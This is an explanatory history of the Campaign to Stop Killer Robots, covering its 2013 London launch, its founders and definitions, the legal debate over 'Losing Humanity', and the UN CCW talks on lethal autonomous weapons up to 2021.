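# The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots: its launch in April 2013, its case for a ban, and its results

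## How the coalition was formed and launched

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a ban on weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention. It launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. By its own account, no such weapon existed at the time. Many of its founders had worked on the campaigns for the treaties that banned antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since May 2013 but have not concluded a treaty. The coalition is now called Stop Killer Robots.

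### The launch and the demand

Article 36, a small British disarmament group, organised the London launch, which began on Monday 22 April with a day-long conference for NGOs at Amnesty International's Human Rights Action Centre. On Tuesday morning the campaign held a press conference at the Frontline Club. At lunchtime a talking robot called David Wreckham handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square, and campaigners delivered a letter asking Prime Minister David Cameron to clarify British policy and support a treaty. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) also describes a briefing in Parliament that afternoon, where the retired admiral Lord West called the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets "quite abhorrent". The spokespeople had engagements until 24 April.

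In its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the campaign demanded a ban on the development, production and use of these weapons, through an international treaty and national laws. International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, mainly governs how armed forces use weapons, whereas the proposed treaty would also cover their development and production.

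The ban was also to be preemptive, meaning that states would agree to it before anyone fielded the weapon. Steve Goose, who directed the arms division at Human Rights Watch, argued in the organisation's launch release that a ban would become impossible once governments had spent money on the weapon and rewritten their military doctrine (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

### Fully autonomous weapons and drones

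The campaign took its definitions from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which sorts robotic weapons by the part a person plays in each attack:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can select targets and fire by itself while a person supervises and can override it.
- With a human out of the loop, the weapon does both without any human input.

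A fully autonomous weapon is one with the human out of the loop. Human Rights Watch also counted weapons with a nominal supervisor whose oversight is too limited to matter. This addition is important because a supervisor may have very little time to intervene. Human Rights Watch quoted the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who said that operators of the American C-RAM gun system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, have half a second to overrule it.

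Remotely piloted drones such as the Predator and Reaper fell outside the definition because a person decides when they fire. This exclusion was awkward in 2013, when drone strikes were far more familiar to the public than autonomous weapons. Some of the coalition's natural allies, including the American peace group Code Pink, campaigned against drones. At the London conference, Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, reported a worry that arguments against removing the human would make weapons with a human in the loop look like the "good" ones. He answered that people could oppose drones on other grounds. According to her *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator, promised to be careful with the wording but did not offer to widen the campaign's demand. Years later she told the writers' group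 Collective 20 that she expected the work against drones and the work against killer robots to merge as the technology advanced.

The campaign also did not oppose military robots in general. *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons*, a 2014 article in Ethik und Militär on the campaign's case, accepted that greater autonomy in weapons could bring military and humanitarian advantages if armed forces pursued it properly.

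### From academic warnings to a coalition, 2004–2012

Academics raised the subject almost a decade before the launch. In 2004 the German physicist Jürgen Altmann and the American physicist Mark Gubrud wrote that "Autonomous 'killer robots' should be prohibited", a line Gubrud later quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* Drawing on just war theory, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his paper *Killer robots* that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought nobody could be held responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.

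Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, took the issue to the press. He learned of the military's plans in early 2007 and spent six months reading US Air Force documents, according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009). He feared that armed forces would give "dumb" machines the power to kill, a much nearer danger than super-intelligent machines. His first proposals were milder than the later campaign's. Scientific American reported that he wanted a global ban only until such weapons could comply with the rules of war.

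In 2009 Sharkey, Altmann, Asaro and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which called for a prohibition on armed autonomous unmanned systems. Its first workshop, held in Berlin the following year, asked for a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. In May 2010 Altmann told British Pugwash, the national branch of a scientists' movement against weapons of mass destruction, that states should ban some military technologies before anyone used them, according to British Pugwash's *Armed robots* (2010). Few people outside these circles responded. Sharkey told the London conference that his years of writing papers and talking to journalists had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel".

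Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, was the first prominent disarmament campaigner to take up the cause. She came across the research while writing about drones. In April 2011 she published an article in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics* calling for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons", and she began talking to NGOs about a joint campaign.

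In March 2012 Article 36 also called for a ban. In *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) it described itself as the first NGO to do so, which is true only if ICRAC, a group of academics, does not count as an NGO. On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. At a wider meeting of disarmament groups in the city that month, representatives of 40 NGOs committed to act against fully autonomous weapons.

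### Why established organisations came late

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had been following the issue since 2007 because nobody was campaigning on it. She explains this absence with a theory of "agenda-vetting", in which a few well-connected organisations decide which proposed causes other groups will take seriously. Their power comes from their position in a network, and in using it they consider, among other things, their ties with other organisations and issues. A cause can therefore fail to gain support even if it has merit and tireless advocates.

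Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, compared landmines and blinding lasers, which had attracted campaigns and then bans, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which had not. She traced much of the difference to choices inside the most central organisations. In 2009 she had also asked leading figures in humanitarian disarmament about autonomous weapons. Many were bemused, and pointed out that civilians faced graver threats and that nobody had built the weapons. She recounted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that one of them said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction."

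Carpenter saw two turning points. The first was a speech in September 2011 in which Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, acknowledged the ethical questions. The second, which she considered more dramatic, was *Losing Humanity*, the report calling for a ban that Human Rights Watch published on 19 November 2012. Within a month, she wrote, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee. *The Politics of Advocacy*, a shorter account in World Politics Review, omits the speech and presents the report alone as the turning point.

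This order of events conflicts with the campaign's own article, *Our first year of campaigning* (2013), which names the seven groups that met in New York in October, a month before the report appeared. The report therefore cannot have drawn in those groups, which later made up seven of the steering committee's nine members. It may have helped to bring in the other two and the wider membership. Thirteen of the organisations at the April conference had joined the campaign, and by mid-May Carpenter counted 29 members.

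This correction weakens her chronology more than her theory. Human Rights Watch was one of the seven, so a central organisation had still adopted the issue before the coalition existed, but the decision came earlier than its publication.

In *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (2019), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Laura Breen raise the more serious objection that Human Rights Watch may have been following a smaller group, Article 36. They cite an interview in which Wareham recalled that autonomous weapons first appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011. The memo then circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency". Human Rights Watch began work on its report soon after Article 36's public call on 5 March 2012. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen infer that NGOs compete to define new issues, and that experienced campaigners look for causes that suit their skills once an earlier campaign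 winds down. They also doubt that Kellenberger's speech could have prompted any of this work, since he mentioned that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties.

Their account contains mistakes. They date the founding meeting to 17 November, but two statements the campaign issued in 2013 give a different date and a partly different list of groups. They also say ICRAC preferred regulation to the ban that Human Rights Watch demanded, but ICRAC had called for prohibition since 2009. The evidence for rivalry is weak too. Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC, and its founders had worked with Goose on cluster munitions, so cooperation would also explain the dates.

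The simpler part of their argument, about time and people, is more convincing. Wareham told Collective 20 that the subject had been on her division's list for years, but that the division had lacked the staff and time to pursue it. The cluster munitions treaty had taken effect only in August 2010. Carpenter's account of gatekeepers explains why Sharkey and his colleagues got nowhere for so long. But the coalition's speed after that had more to do with people who had built this kind of coalition before and were free to build another.

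### Structure and methods

A steering committee of nine NGOs made the coalition's decisions. Membership was open to any NGO, community group or professional association that supported the ban and would work for it.

| Steering committee member | At the October 2012 meeting? | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Yes | Landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | Yes | Academics and other experts on military robots |
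| Nobel Women's Initiative | Yes | Founded by Williams and five other laureates |
| Pugwash Conferences on Science & World Affairs | Yes | Elimination of weapons of mass destruction |
| Article 36 (UK) | Yes | Led by veterans of the cluster munitions campaign |
| IKV Pax Christi (Netherlands) | Yes | Co-founder of the Cluster Munition Coalition |
| Mines Action Canada | Yes | Landmines and cluster munitions |
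| Association for Aid and Relief Japan | Joined later | Helped persuade Japan to ban landmines |
| Women's International League for Peace and Freedom | Joined later | General disarmament, founded as a women's peace group |

Wareham, who ran the coalition day to day, had helped Williams coordinate the landmine campaign in the 1990s. Thomas Nash, the director of Article 36, had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition from 2004 to 2011. The three best-known spokespeople were Williams, her husband Goose, and Sharkey. Williams explained why NGOs were coming together, Sharkey explained the technology, and Goose argued that a ban was necessary and achievable.

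The landmine campaign was the model. Six NGOs had formed its steering committee in New York in October 1992, twenty years before the killer robots meeting, and agreed on one clear goal, a total ban. Its members then used the same approach against cluster munitions. This approach, called humanitarian disarmament, starts from the harm weapons do to civilians, and NGOs lead much of the work. "We don't do arms control," Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, because in her view arms control meant controlling weapons.

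The coalition was an international umbrella for national campaigns that each worked in their own way. Goose told the conference that the coalition would need a core group of friendly governments, as well as the Red Cross and UN agencies. Campaigners planned approaches to members of parliament, an open letter from Nobel laureates and a statement by scientists.

The campaign could not show the public amputees, survivors and casualty figures, as the earlier campaigns had, because autonomous weapons had no victims. Goose saw this as a disadvantage but also as a big advantage, because governments had not yet committed themselves to the weapons. His precedent was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states had also agreed to before the weapons came into use. Brian Wood of Amnesty International was more cautious about the comparison with landmines. He told the conference that dozens of countries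 had made mines, while only a few were developing autonomous weapons, and that those few would have to change their view of their own interests.

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer later turned this kind of doubt into a criticism of the whole strategy. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), they argued that the campaign had copied its predecessors, even though autonomy is more abstract than a mine and less clearly a violation of the laws of war.

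### What the founders chose and what they left open

Sources differ on attendance at the 22 April conference. The launch statement, issued the next day, listed 60 people from 33 NGOs. Wareham's report, dated 30 August, listed about 65 people from 30 groups and is the better source because it included their names.

The name was one of the few settled matters. Most people in the communications workshop were comfortable with "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", which they found confrontational and likely to get attention. They preferred "stop" to "ban". Some thought the logo boring. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen credit Williams with inventing the phrase "killer robots", but Altmann and Gubrud had used it in 2004. The phrase called science fiction to mind, and at the launch Sharkey had to explain that the campaign did not mean self-willed machines like the Terminator.

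Participants in the technical workshop broadly agreed that humans must keep control over attacks. They found it harder to agree on how much control was needed, and where a ban should begin on the range from remote control to full autonomy. Richard Moyes of Article 36 reported that having a person involved guaranteed little, since someone who presses a fire button whenever a red light comes on adds almost nothing to the decision. Participants also feared that any line they drew would seem to approve everything on the permitted side. Those in the legal workshop thought it was too early to define fully autonomous weapons because treaty negotiators usually settle definitions last.

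Missile defences were the hardest case. Ships and bases already carried guns that could detect an incoming missile and fire at it with little or no human input, and Moyes's group accepted that these were useful. According to *Campaign launch in London* (2013), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the British Ministry of Defence responded to the launch by saying that the navy's Phalanx gun had an automatic mode but that a human operator oversaw the whole engagement. *Losing Humanity* had called such systems automatic, because they carry out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, and had treated them as a step towards autonomy. Asaro suggested leaving the question to treaty negotiators. Wareham later said that the campaign was not pursuing existing defences such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome.

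Participants in several workshops wanted the ban to apply outside war as well. If it covered only armed conflict, a government could deny that it was in one and use the weapons against its own population. They favoured a prohibition "under any circumstances", which would cover policing and bring in human rights law. This raised a question about machines that might decide by themselves to use tear gas or detain someone, which the conference did not resolve.

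The founders had not chosen a forum for negotiating a treaty. The landmine and cluster munition treaties were both negotiated outside the UN, but Wood thought this would be very difficult when the countries developing the weapons were so few and so powerful. He suggested a conference under the UN General Assembly. Participants in the outreach workshop preferred to study governments' positions before deciding. Their next opportunity was at the Human Rights Council in Geneva at the end of May, where Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was due to present a report on lethal autonomous robots.

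## The argument of "Losing Humanity" and the replies to it

*Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, set out the campaign's main argument five months before the launch. Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both organisations, wrote it with the help of two students. Sharkey reviewed the technical parts, and Human Rights Watch thanked Williams in the acknowledgements for encouraging it to take up the subject.

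### Evidence, forecast and recommendations

Docherty relied heavily on military planning documents. The US Department of Defense was spending about $6 billion a year on unmanned systems and planned to reduce human control over them gradually. An American roadmap for ground robots listed full autonomy as the ultimate goal, and the US Air Force predicted that by 2030 people would be the weakest component in many systems. The American and British militaries both promised to keep people in control, but the American promise applied only "for the foreseeable future". Docherty welcomed these promises but noted that they left room for a change of policy.

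Docherty also described existing weapons that had some autonomy. In 2010 South Korea had installed SGR-1 sentry guns in the Demilitarized Zone for testing, at $200,000 each. They could detect a person two miles away by day. They needed a human command to fire, although an engineering journal reported that they had an automatic mode. Israel's Harpy flew by itself to a patrol area, searched for hostile radar signals and attacked with an explosive warhead. Docherty counted it as a precursor to fully autonomous weapons, though she didn't mention anyone approving the target.

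Some military and robotics experts had predicted that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years of 2012. Others thought weapons with human-level intelligence were much further off or impossible.

Human Rights Watch asked states for the ban that the campaign later demanded. It also asked them to review any technology that could lead to such weapons, starting at the earliest stage, and to publish their conclusions. It asked roboticists to adopt a professional code of conduct like those in synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

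### The four legal tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Human Rights Watch checked fully autonomous weapons as a class in this way, using three rules of international humanitarian law and an older clause about public conscience.

Distinction requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. This is hardest where fighters wear no uniform and soldiers have to identify them by their conduct. Docherty doubted that a robot's sensors would be good enough, but her main argument was that a robot could not judge people's intentions. In her example, two children are playing with toy guns close to a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting for them to stop. The soldier could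 recognise her fear and see that the children were only playing, but a fully autonomous weapon might register just two armed figures and someone running towards it, and open fire. Citing the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, Docherty argued that a system without emotions could not predict the emotions of others, and that no technical fix would change this.

The example shows what a crude system would get wrong, but not that a machine must feel fear to recognise it in a voice or a movement. Docherty also gave no figures on how often soldiers judge such scenes correctly.

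Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The two have no common unit, so the law relies on the judgement of a reasonable commander. Docherty imagined an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus may appear. The value of killing that leader also changes with the course of the war. She argued that programmers could not foresee every such combination and that no algorithm could make the value judgement.

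Military necessity limits force to what an army needs to defeat its enemy. Docherty gave the example of a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The intruder may be faking an injury or may be too badly wounded to pose a threat, in which case the law forbids a second shot. She thought the robot would struggle to tell the difference.

The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, protects civilians and combatants under the "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Docherty's evidence was a survey in which more than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life. This was the weakest of her four tests. She acknowledged that there was no consensus, and she wrote in her summary that the weapons would "likely" contravene the clause, but in the main text only that they "might".

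### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Michael Schmitt (2013), who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, accused Human Rights Watch in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* of confusing the rules on which weapons are lawful with the rules on how weapons may be used. A rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can use it to murder a civilian, while a biological weapon is unlawful even against soldiers. An autonomous weapon would be unlawful in itself, like a biological weapon, only if it had a defect that made it unlawful in every setting for which its makers intended it.

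His precedent was the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. It was too inaccurate to use lawfully against cities, but it could lawfully be used against troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, armed forces could lawfully use an autonomous weapon that could not tell a soldier from a civilian against a tank formation in remote desert, or from warships on the high seas far from shipping lanes, if they could confine it to those areas. A weapon meant for killing people in cities would be unlawful unless it could distinguish soldiers from civilians.

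Schmitt was right about existing law, and his cases refute the claim that no fully autonomous weapon could comply with it. They are a weaker objection to the proposed treaty. Docherty had written that no treaty prohibited these weapons as a class, and states can ban a weapon that has some lawful uses, as most did with antipersonnel landmines. Her argument about distinction also dealt mainly with wars fought among civilians, which she considered typical of recent conflicts.

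On proportionality, Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future. But he argued that a machine could estimate civilian casualties as armed forces already did, with a standard procedure that considered factors such as a weapon's precision, its blast and the structure of nearby buildings. A person could then set in advance the most civilian harm that destroying one tank would justify, and the machine might raise this limit if it found a concentration of tanks. Docherty's objection still applies to this limit, because either the machine makes part of the judgement by adjusting it, or a person has made the judgement without knowing the circumstances of the attack.

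Schmitt gave little weight to Docherty's other two tests, military necessity and the Martens Clause. He considered military necessity a principle underlying all the law of war, not a separate rule, and thought that treaties now left few cases for the clause to cover. He also found it inexplicable that Docherty had omitted the duty to take precautions. That duty requires an attacker to choose the available weapon that would do least harm to civilians, if it offers the same military advantage. It would forbid an autonomous weapon whenever a human-controlled one was safer for civilians and equally practical. If the autonomous weapon was safer, a ban would put civilians at greater risk.

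### Arkin and the comparison with soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose research the US Army partly funded, was trying to build such a safer weapon. His "ethical governor" is software that would check a robot's decision to attack before the robot could fire. As Human Rights Watch described it, the governor first blocks any attack that would break the laws of war or the army's rules of engagement. Even a permitted attack goes ahead only if the robot's orders require it. The software then estimates the military effect and the damage to civilians, and uses an algorithm to compare them. The robot may fire only if the attack passes every check and keeps civilian damage as low as the military purpose allows.

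Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), argued that robots should be compared with real soldiers, who commit atrocities in every era. A robot need not protect itself, so it could hold fire when unsure of a target. It could also have better sensors, combine information faster, and report crimes by the soldiers beside it, and it would feel no anger or fear. If robots did obey the law better than people, he thought, there might be a moral duty to use them. He compared this duty to Human Rights Watch's own position on using precision-guided munitions in cities.

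Both sides cited the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Schmitt and Arkin saw this as a human error that a machine might have avoided. Docherty saw it as a reason for great care with automatic defences, because the ship's defence system was automatic.

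Arkin had tested only a prototype in simulation, and he expected robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations. In a later exchange, he gave room clearing, action against snipers and guarding a perimeter as examples. He supported the moratorium that the UN rapporteur Christof Heyns proposed in 2013, and said he was not averse to a ban. In the short term, both he and Human Rights Watch wanted these weapons kept off the battlefield.

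Human Rights Watch answered that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. A soldier facing a child who is pointing a gun might remember his or her own children and try to avoid shooting, even though the law would permit it. A robot would not feel this reluctance. Schmitt replied that unchecked emotion had also driven the killing in Rwanda and the Balkans. The argument went no further because neither side had figures for how many civilians had been spared out of mercy or killed out of rage.

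The dispute has not been settled since. *Crimes of Dispassion*, a later article in moral philosophy, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, and that killing by routine and under authority weakens moral restraint. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, replying to critics including Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, doubted that he and they would ever agree on the weapons' potential.

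### Easier wars and the accountability gap

Human Rights Watch also objected that leaders would go to war more readily if their own troops faced no danger, while civilians in the war zone would still die. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman replied in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that people had said the same of drones and high-altitude bombing. They also considered the reasoning morally wrong because it uses soldiers and civilians as hostages, denying them an available protection so that politicians will hesitate before a war.

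The other objection concerned accountability. Docherty assumed that a fully autonomous weapon would sooner or later kill civilians unlawfully, and she considered four candidates for the blame:

- A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only after failing to prevent or punish it, and only if the commander knew or should have known about it. Docherty accepted that this would cover reckless deployment. It would not cover a commander who could not foresee what the robot would do or reprogram it in the field.
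- A programmer cannot predict every decision the machine will make in a complex battle, and would be guilty of a war crime only if he or she intended it.
- Courts do not usually punish manufacturers for the way armies use their weapons. Few victims of war could afford to sue a foreign company anyway.
- The robot itself would not fear punishment, and altering its software would hardly satisfy the victims.

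Schmitt called this a false premise, since people would still program the weapon and decide where to use it. Anyone who programmed it to commit war crimes would be liable. An operator who sent a weapon that could not recognise civilians into a place full of them would also be liable, as would a commander who knew and did nothing. But all these people are at fault, and Docherty had already accepted liability for recklessness. The gap she described arises when everyone acted reasonably and the machine still attacked the wrong people.

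The main disagreement is over whether such an event would be an accident or a choice by the machine. Schmitt compared a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to a missile that loses guidance, which is not a crime when it happens by accident. Docherty, following Sparrow, regarded the event as the machine's choice, for which someone ought to answer. Anderson and Waxman accepted the gap in accountability. They considered the responsibility of states more important than trials of individuals, and did not want to give up a real reduction in deaths merely to ensure there was always a person to blame.

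### Whether a ban could work

Anderson and Waxman also argued that a ban would fail in practice. The states most likely to build autonomous weapons would have the least interest in joining, and members could cheat because the same technology has civilian uses. They added that a ban on development would prevent anyone from finding out whether the weapons could spare civilians.

Anderson and Waxman's most original point was that autonomy would arrive in small steps. A scouting robot might at first only alert its operator to a suspected gunman. A later version might fire unless the operator vetoed it, and the next might request permission only when it predicted civilian harm above a set level. They argued that states would find it very hard to agree on the step at which the robot became illegal. They preferred national legal reviews and shared standards that would develop with the technology.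 They expected responsible states to begin with simple rules, such as forbidding a weapon to fire if it detected any person within a certain distance of the target.

Supporters of a ban had partial answers. Human Rights Watch admitted that where to draw the line needed further study, and said it did not want to block all work in robotics. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro proposed that a weapon should count as autonomous if it carried out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control. This definition identifies the functions that matter but leaves open how much control is enough.

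The record of past weapons bans is also inconclusive. Anderson and Waxman acknowledged that the prohibition of poison gas had worked well for most of a century, while older attempts to outlaw submarines and military aircraft had failed. They warned that an unlawful autonomous weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one. That is a good reason to want binding rules, though the likely sellers of such weapons may be the least willing to accept them.

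### What a permanent ban needs

Even a workable ban needs a reason to stay in force. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, published before *Losing Humanity*, Asaro (2012) separated the empirical question of whether a machine could make acceptable decisions about killing from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. The arguments for a ban divide in much the same way if we imagine a machine that obeys the laws of war perfectly.

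| Claim against fully autonomous weapons | Would it hold for a perfectly law-abiding machine? |
|---|---|
| They cannot apply distinction, proportionality and military necessity | No |
| Nobody would answer for their unlawful killings | No, because there would be none |
| They would fire on civilians if a dictator ordered it | No, though a dictator could choose a machine without legal limits |
| They would show no mercy where the law permits killing | Yes |
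| They would make it easier to start a war | Yes |
| They offend the public conscience | Yes, as long as the public objects |
| No machine should decide to kill a person | Yes |

Most of *Losing Humanity* concerns claims that would not hold for a machine able to comply with the laws of war. These claims are good grounds for keeping the weapons out of use until someone shows that they can comply, which is the moratorium that Arkin supported. They justify a permanent ban only if no machine will ever comply, and Anderson and Waxman saw no basis for such a sweeping prediction about a young technology. Docherty's practical reason for acting early was that she expected armies to field the weapons before the software was ready and then resist giving them up. But a treaty that states could later review would also address that concern.

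The claim that autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war applies to many weapons that nobody proposes to ban for that reason. Public conscience may shift as people get used to trusting machines with their lives, which Anderson and Waxman expected to happen with driverless cars. Human soldiers' capacity for mercy has to be weighed against their capacity for rage. The case for a permanent ban therefore depends mostly on the claim that no machine should decide to kill, which Docherty barely developed but Asaro made central to his argument.

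Asaro held that each use of lethal force requires an informed and considered human decision. He argued that the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, have to be interpreted. Under Red Cross guidance, for example, a civilian has joined the fighting only if their act does enough harm, causes it directly and is meant to help one side against the other, and each of these conditions calls for interpretation. He also argued that the law imposes a duty to deliberate, which a machine would not fulfil merely by reaching the right answer. He would reject an automated judge in court for the same reason, however well it performed. He was equally critical of a poorly trained person approving targets from a list under time pressure.

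Anderson and Waxman replied that one either accepts this principle or does not. They thought the important thing was how reliably a fighter, human or machine, met the legal standard. The comparison with courts is also strained, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers without judging them as individuals. Asaro's position can survive this difficulty, since a person still decides on each attack. But it is a moral conviction, which no test of a weapon could confirm or refute.

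### The case in 2025 and 2026

Human Rights Watch has since moved closer to Asaro's position. Its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), again written with the Harvard clinic, bases its case on international human rights law, which applies in peacetime and therefore to policing as well as war. The accompanying press release, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), lists the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy among those at risk. An article on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quotes Human Rights Watch as objecting that machine decisions over life and death conflict with human dignity. This objection would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

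In *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation*, Stop Killer Robots similarly calls for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. This would not cover guns designed only to shoot down missiles. According to Human Rights Watch's web page *Killer Robots*, the coalition now wants a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons, a more flexible demand than the outright ban it sought in 2013.

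The forecast of 20 to 30 years now looks cautious. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Sweden Should Oppose Killer Robots* (2025) that people still made the final decisions on specific attacks, but that developers were building autonomy into new weapons for Ukraine. It also cited a UN report that loitering munitions, which circle searching for a target and attack when they detect one, had "hunted down" fighters in Libya. The UN's wording, "remotely engaged", leaves it unclear whether a person approved those attacks. By June 2026, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the organisation described the military adoption of AI as a global phenomenon.

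Docherty's claim that machines could not interpret human behaviour has held up less well. General-purpose AI models can now look at a picture of children with toy guns and explain what is probably happening. It is harder to do this within seconds, from a moving weapon and against an enemy who is trying to deceive it, but the task no longer obviously requires human emotions.

The warning about nominal supervision has held up better. "Losing Humanity" cited research on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. In Gaza the Israeli military has used two digital systems, Gospel and Lavender, to inform its choice of targets. These systems fall outside the 2012 definition because they do not fire weapons, but the people who act on their output are prone to the same bias.

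## How the demand reached the UN weapons talks, and what they produced

The campaign's demand entered UN weapons talks through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty of 1980. Its rules on weapons are all in five separate protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States adopted the newest in 2003. The convention had 117 member states in 2013 and 128 in 2026. They meet every year and hold a review conference about every five years.

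States in the CCW decide by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A single state can therefore block a proposal by objecting to it. Many other international bodies can vote when they fail to reach consensus, but the CCW does not, even on procedure.

### The precedent of blinding lasers

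At the first review conference, in October 1995, CCW members adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies had developed these weapons but had not yet used them in war. Goose and other campaigners considered the protocol the closest precedent, partly because states had adopted it in the same forum under the same consensus rule.

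The comparison has limits, because the protocol does not forbid development or production, which the campaign wanted its own treaty to ban. It also does not cover the lasers that armies use to measure distances or guide bombs, even if these blind someone by accident. Governments could therefore give up one way of injuring people without losing much military capability, whereas they could add autonomy to almost any weapon. The United States had also renounced the use of blinding lasers a few weeks before the conference, so it had no reason to block the protocol.

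### From launch to mandate in seven months

Heyns, the UN rapporteur, published his report about a week after the London launch. He asked every government to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, transferring and using lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on an international framework. He also proposed a high-level panel of experts. A moratorium left open whether the weapons might one day be acceptable, so a government could welcome the report without supporting the campaign's call for a ban.

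Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 20 states that spoke, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. None disputed that the subject needed urgent attention. Only Britain opposed a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient. Human Rights Watch (2013) dated the debate to 29 May and counted more than two dozen speakers. The campaign's figure is easier to check because its account identifies 16 of the 20.

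In October another 15 states gave their views for the first time at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York. On 16 October the International Committee for Robot Arms Control released a statement in which 272 engineers, roboticists and other experts called for a ban. They saw no clear scientific evidence that robot weapons could identify targets accurately or judge proportionality, then or in the foreseeable future.

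France was due to chair the CCW's annual meeting in November, and its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, had been consulting other governments about adding the subject to the CCW's programme. Eighteen states responded to his draft mandate at the meeting, and almost all supported it and none opposed it. Pakistan, perhaps the strongest supporter of a ban, cited the blinding-laser protocol. The members adopted the mandate on 15 November, to applause from campaigners.

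The mandate provided for a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014 to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), followed by a report from the chair. It did not define these weapons or mention a treaty. Simon-Michel said he had deliberately kept the mandate broad because the effort to define the problem was just starting.

Governments agreed to the meeting quickly largely because its terms were so broad. Pakistan could regard it as a step towards a ban, while the United States, which wanted as much time as possible for reflection, could regard it as only a discussion. No government had to give anything up, so none had a strong reason to object. The campaign noted that diplomats also did not want the CCW to stall like the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, which had done no substantive work since 1997.

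Carpenter called the mandate a tremendous success in setting the agenda. But she warned on the blog Duck of Minerva that the consensus rule would make it easy for opponents to weaken any new norm, and that the CCW had regulated most of the weapons it covers instead of banning them. If the talks went badly, she expected NGOs to take their cause elsewhere, as they had done before.

### Thirteen years of talks

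Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The review conference of December 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body open to all members, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit anything.

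By the review conference of December 2021, most members wanted a legally binding treaty or protocol. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 states, called the need for one urgent. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed a binding protocol. The members settled on a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Switzerland and 15 other states responded with a joint statement against the abuse of consensus.

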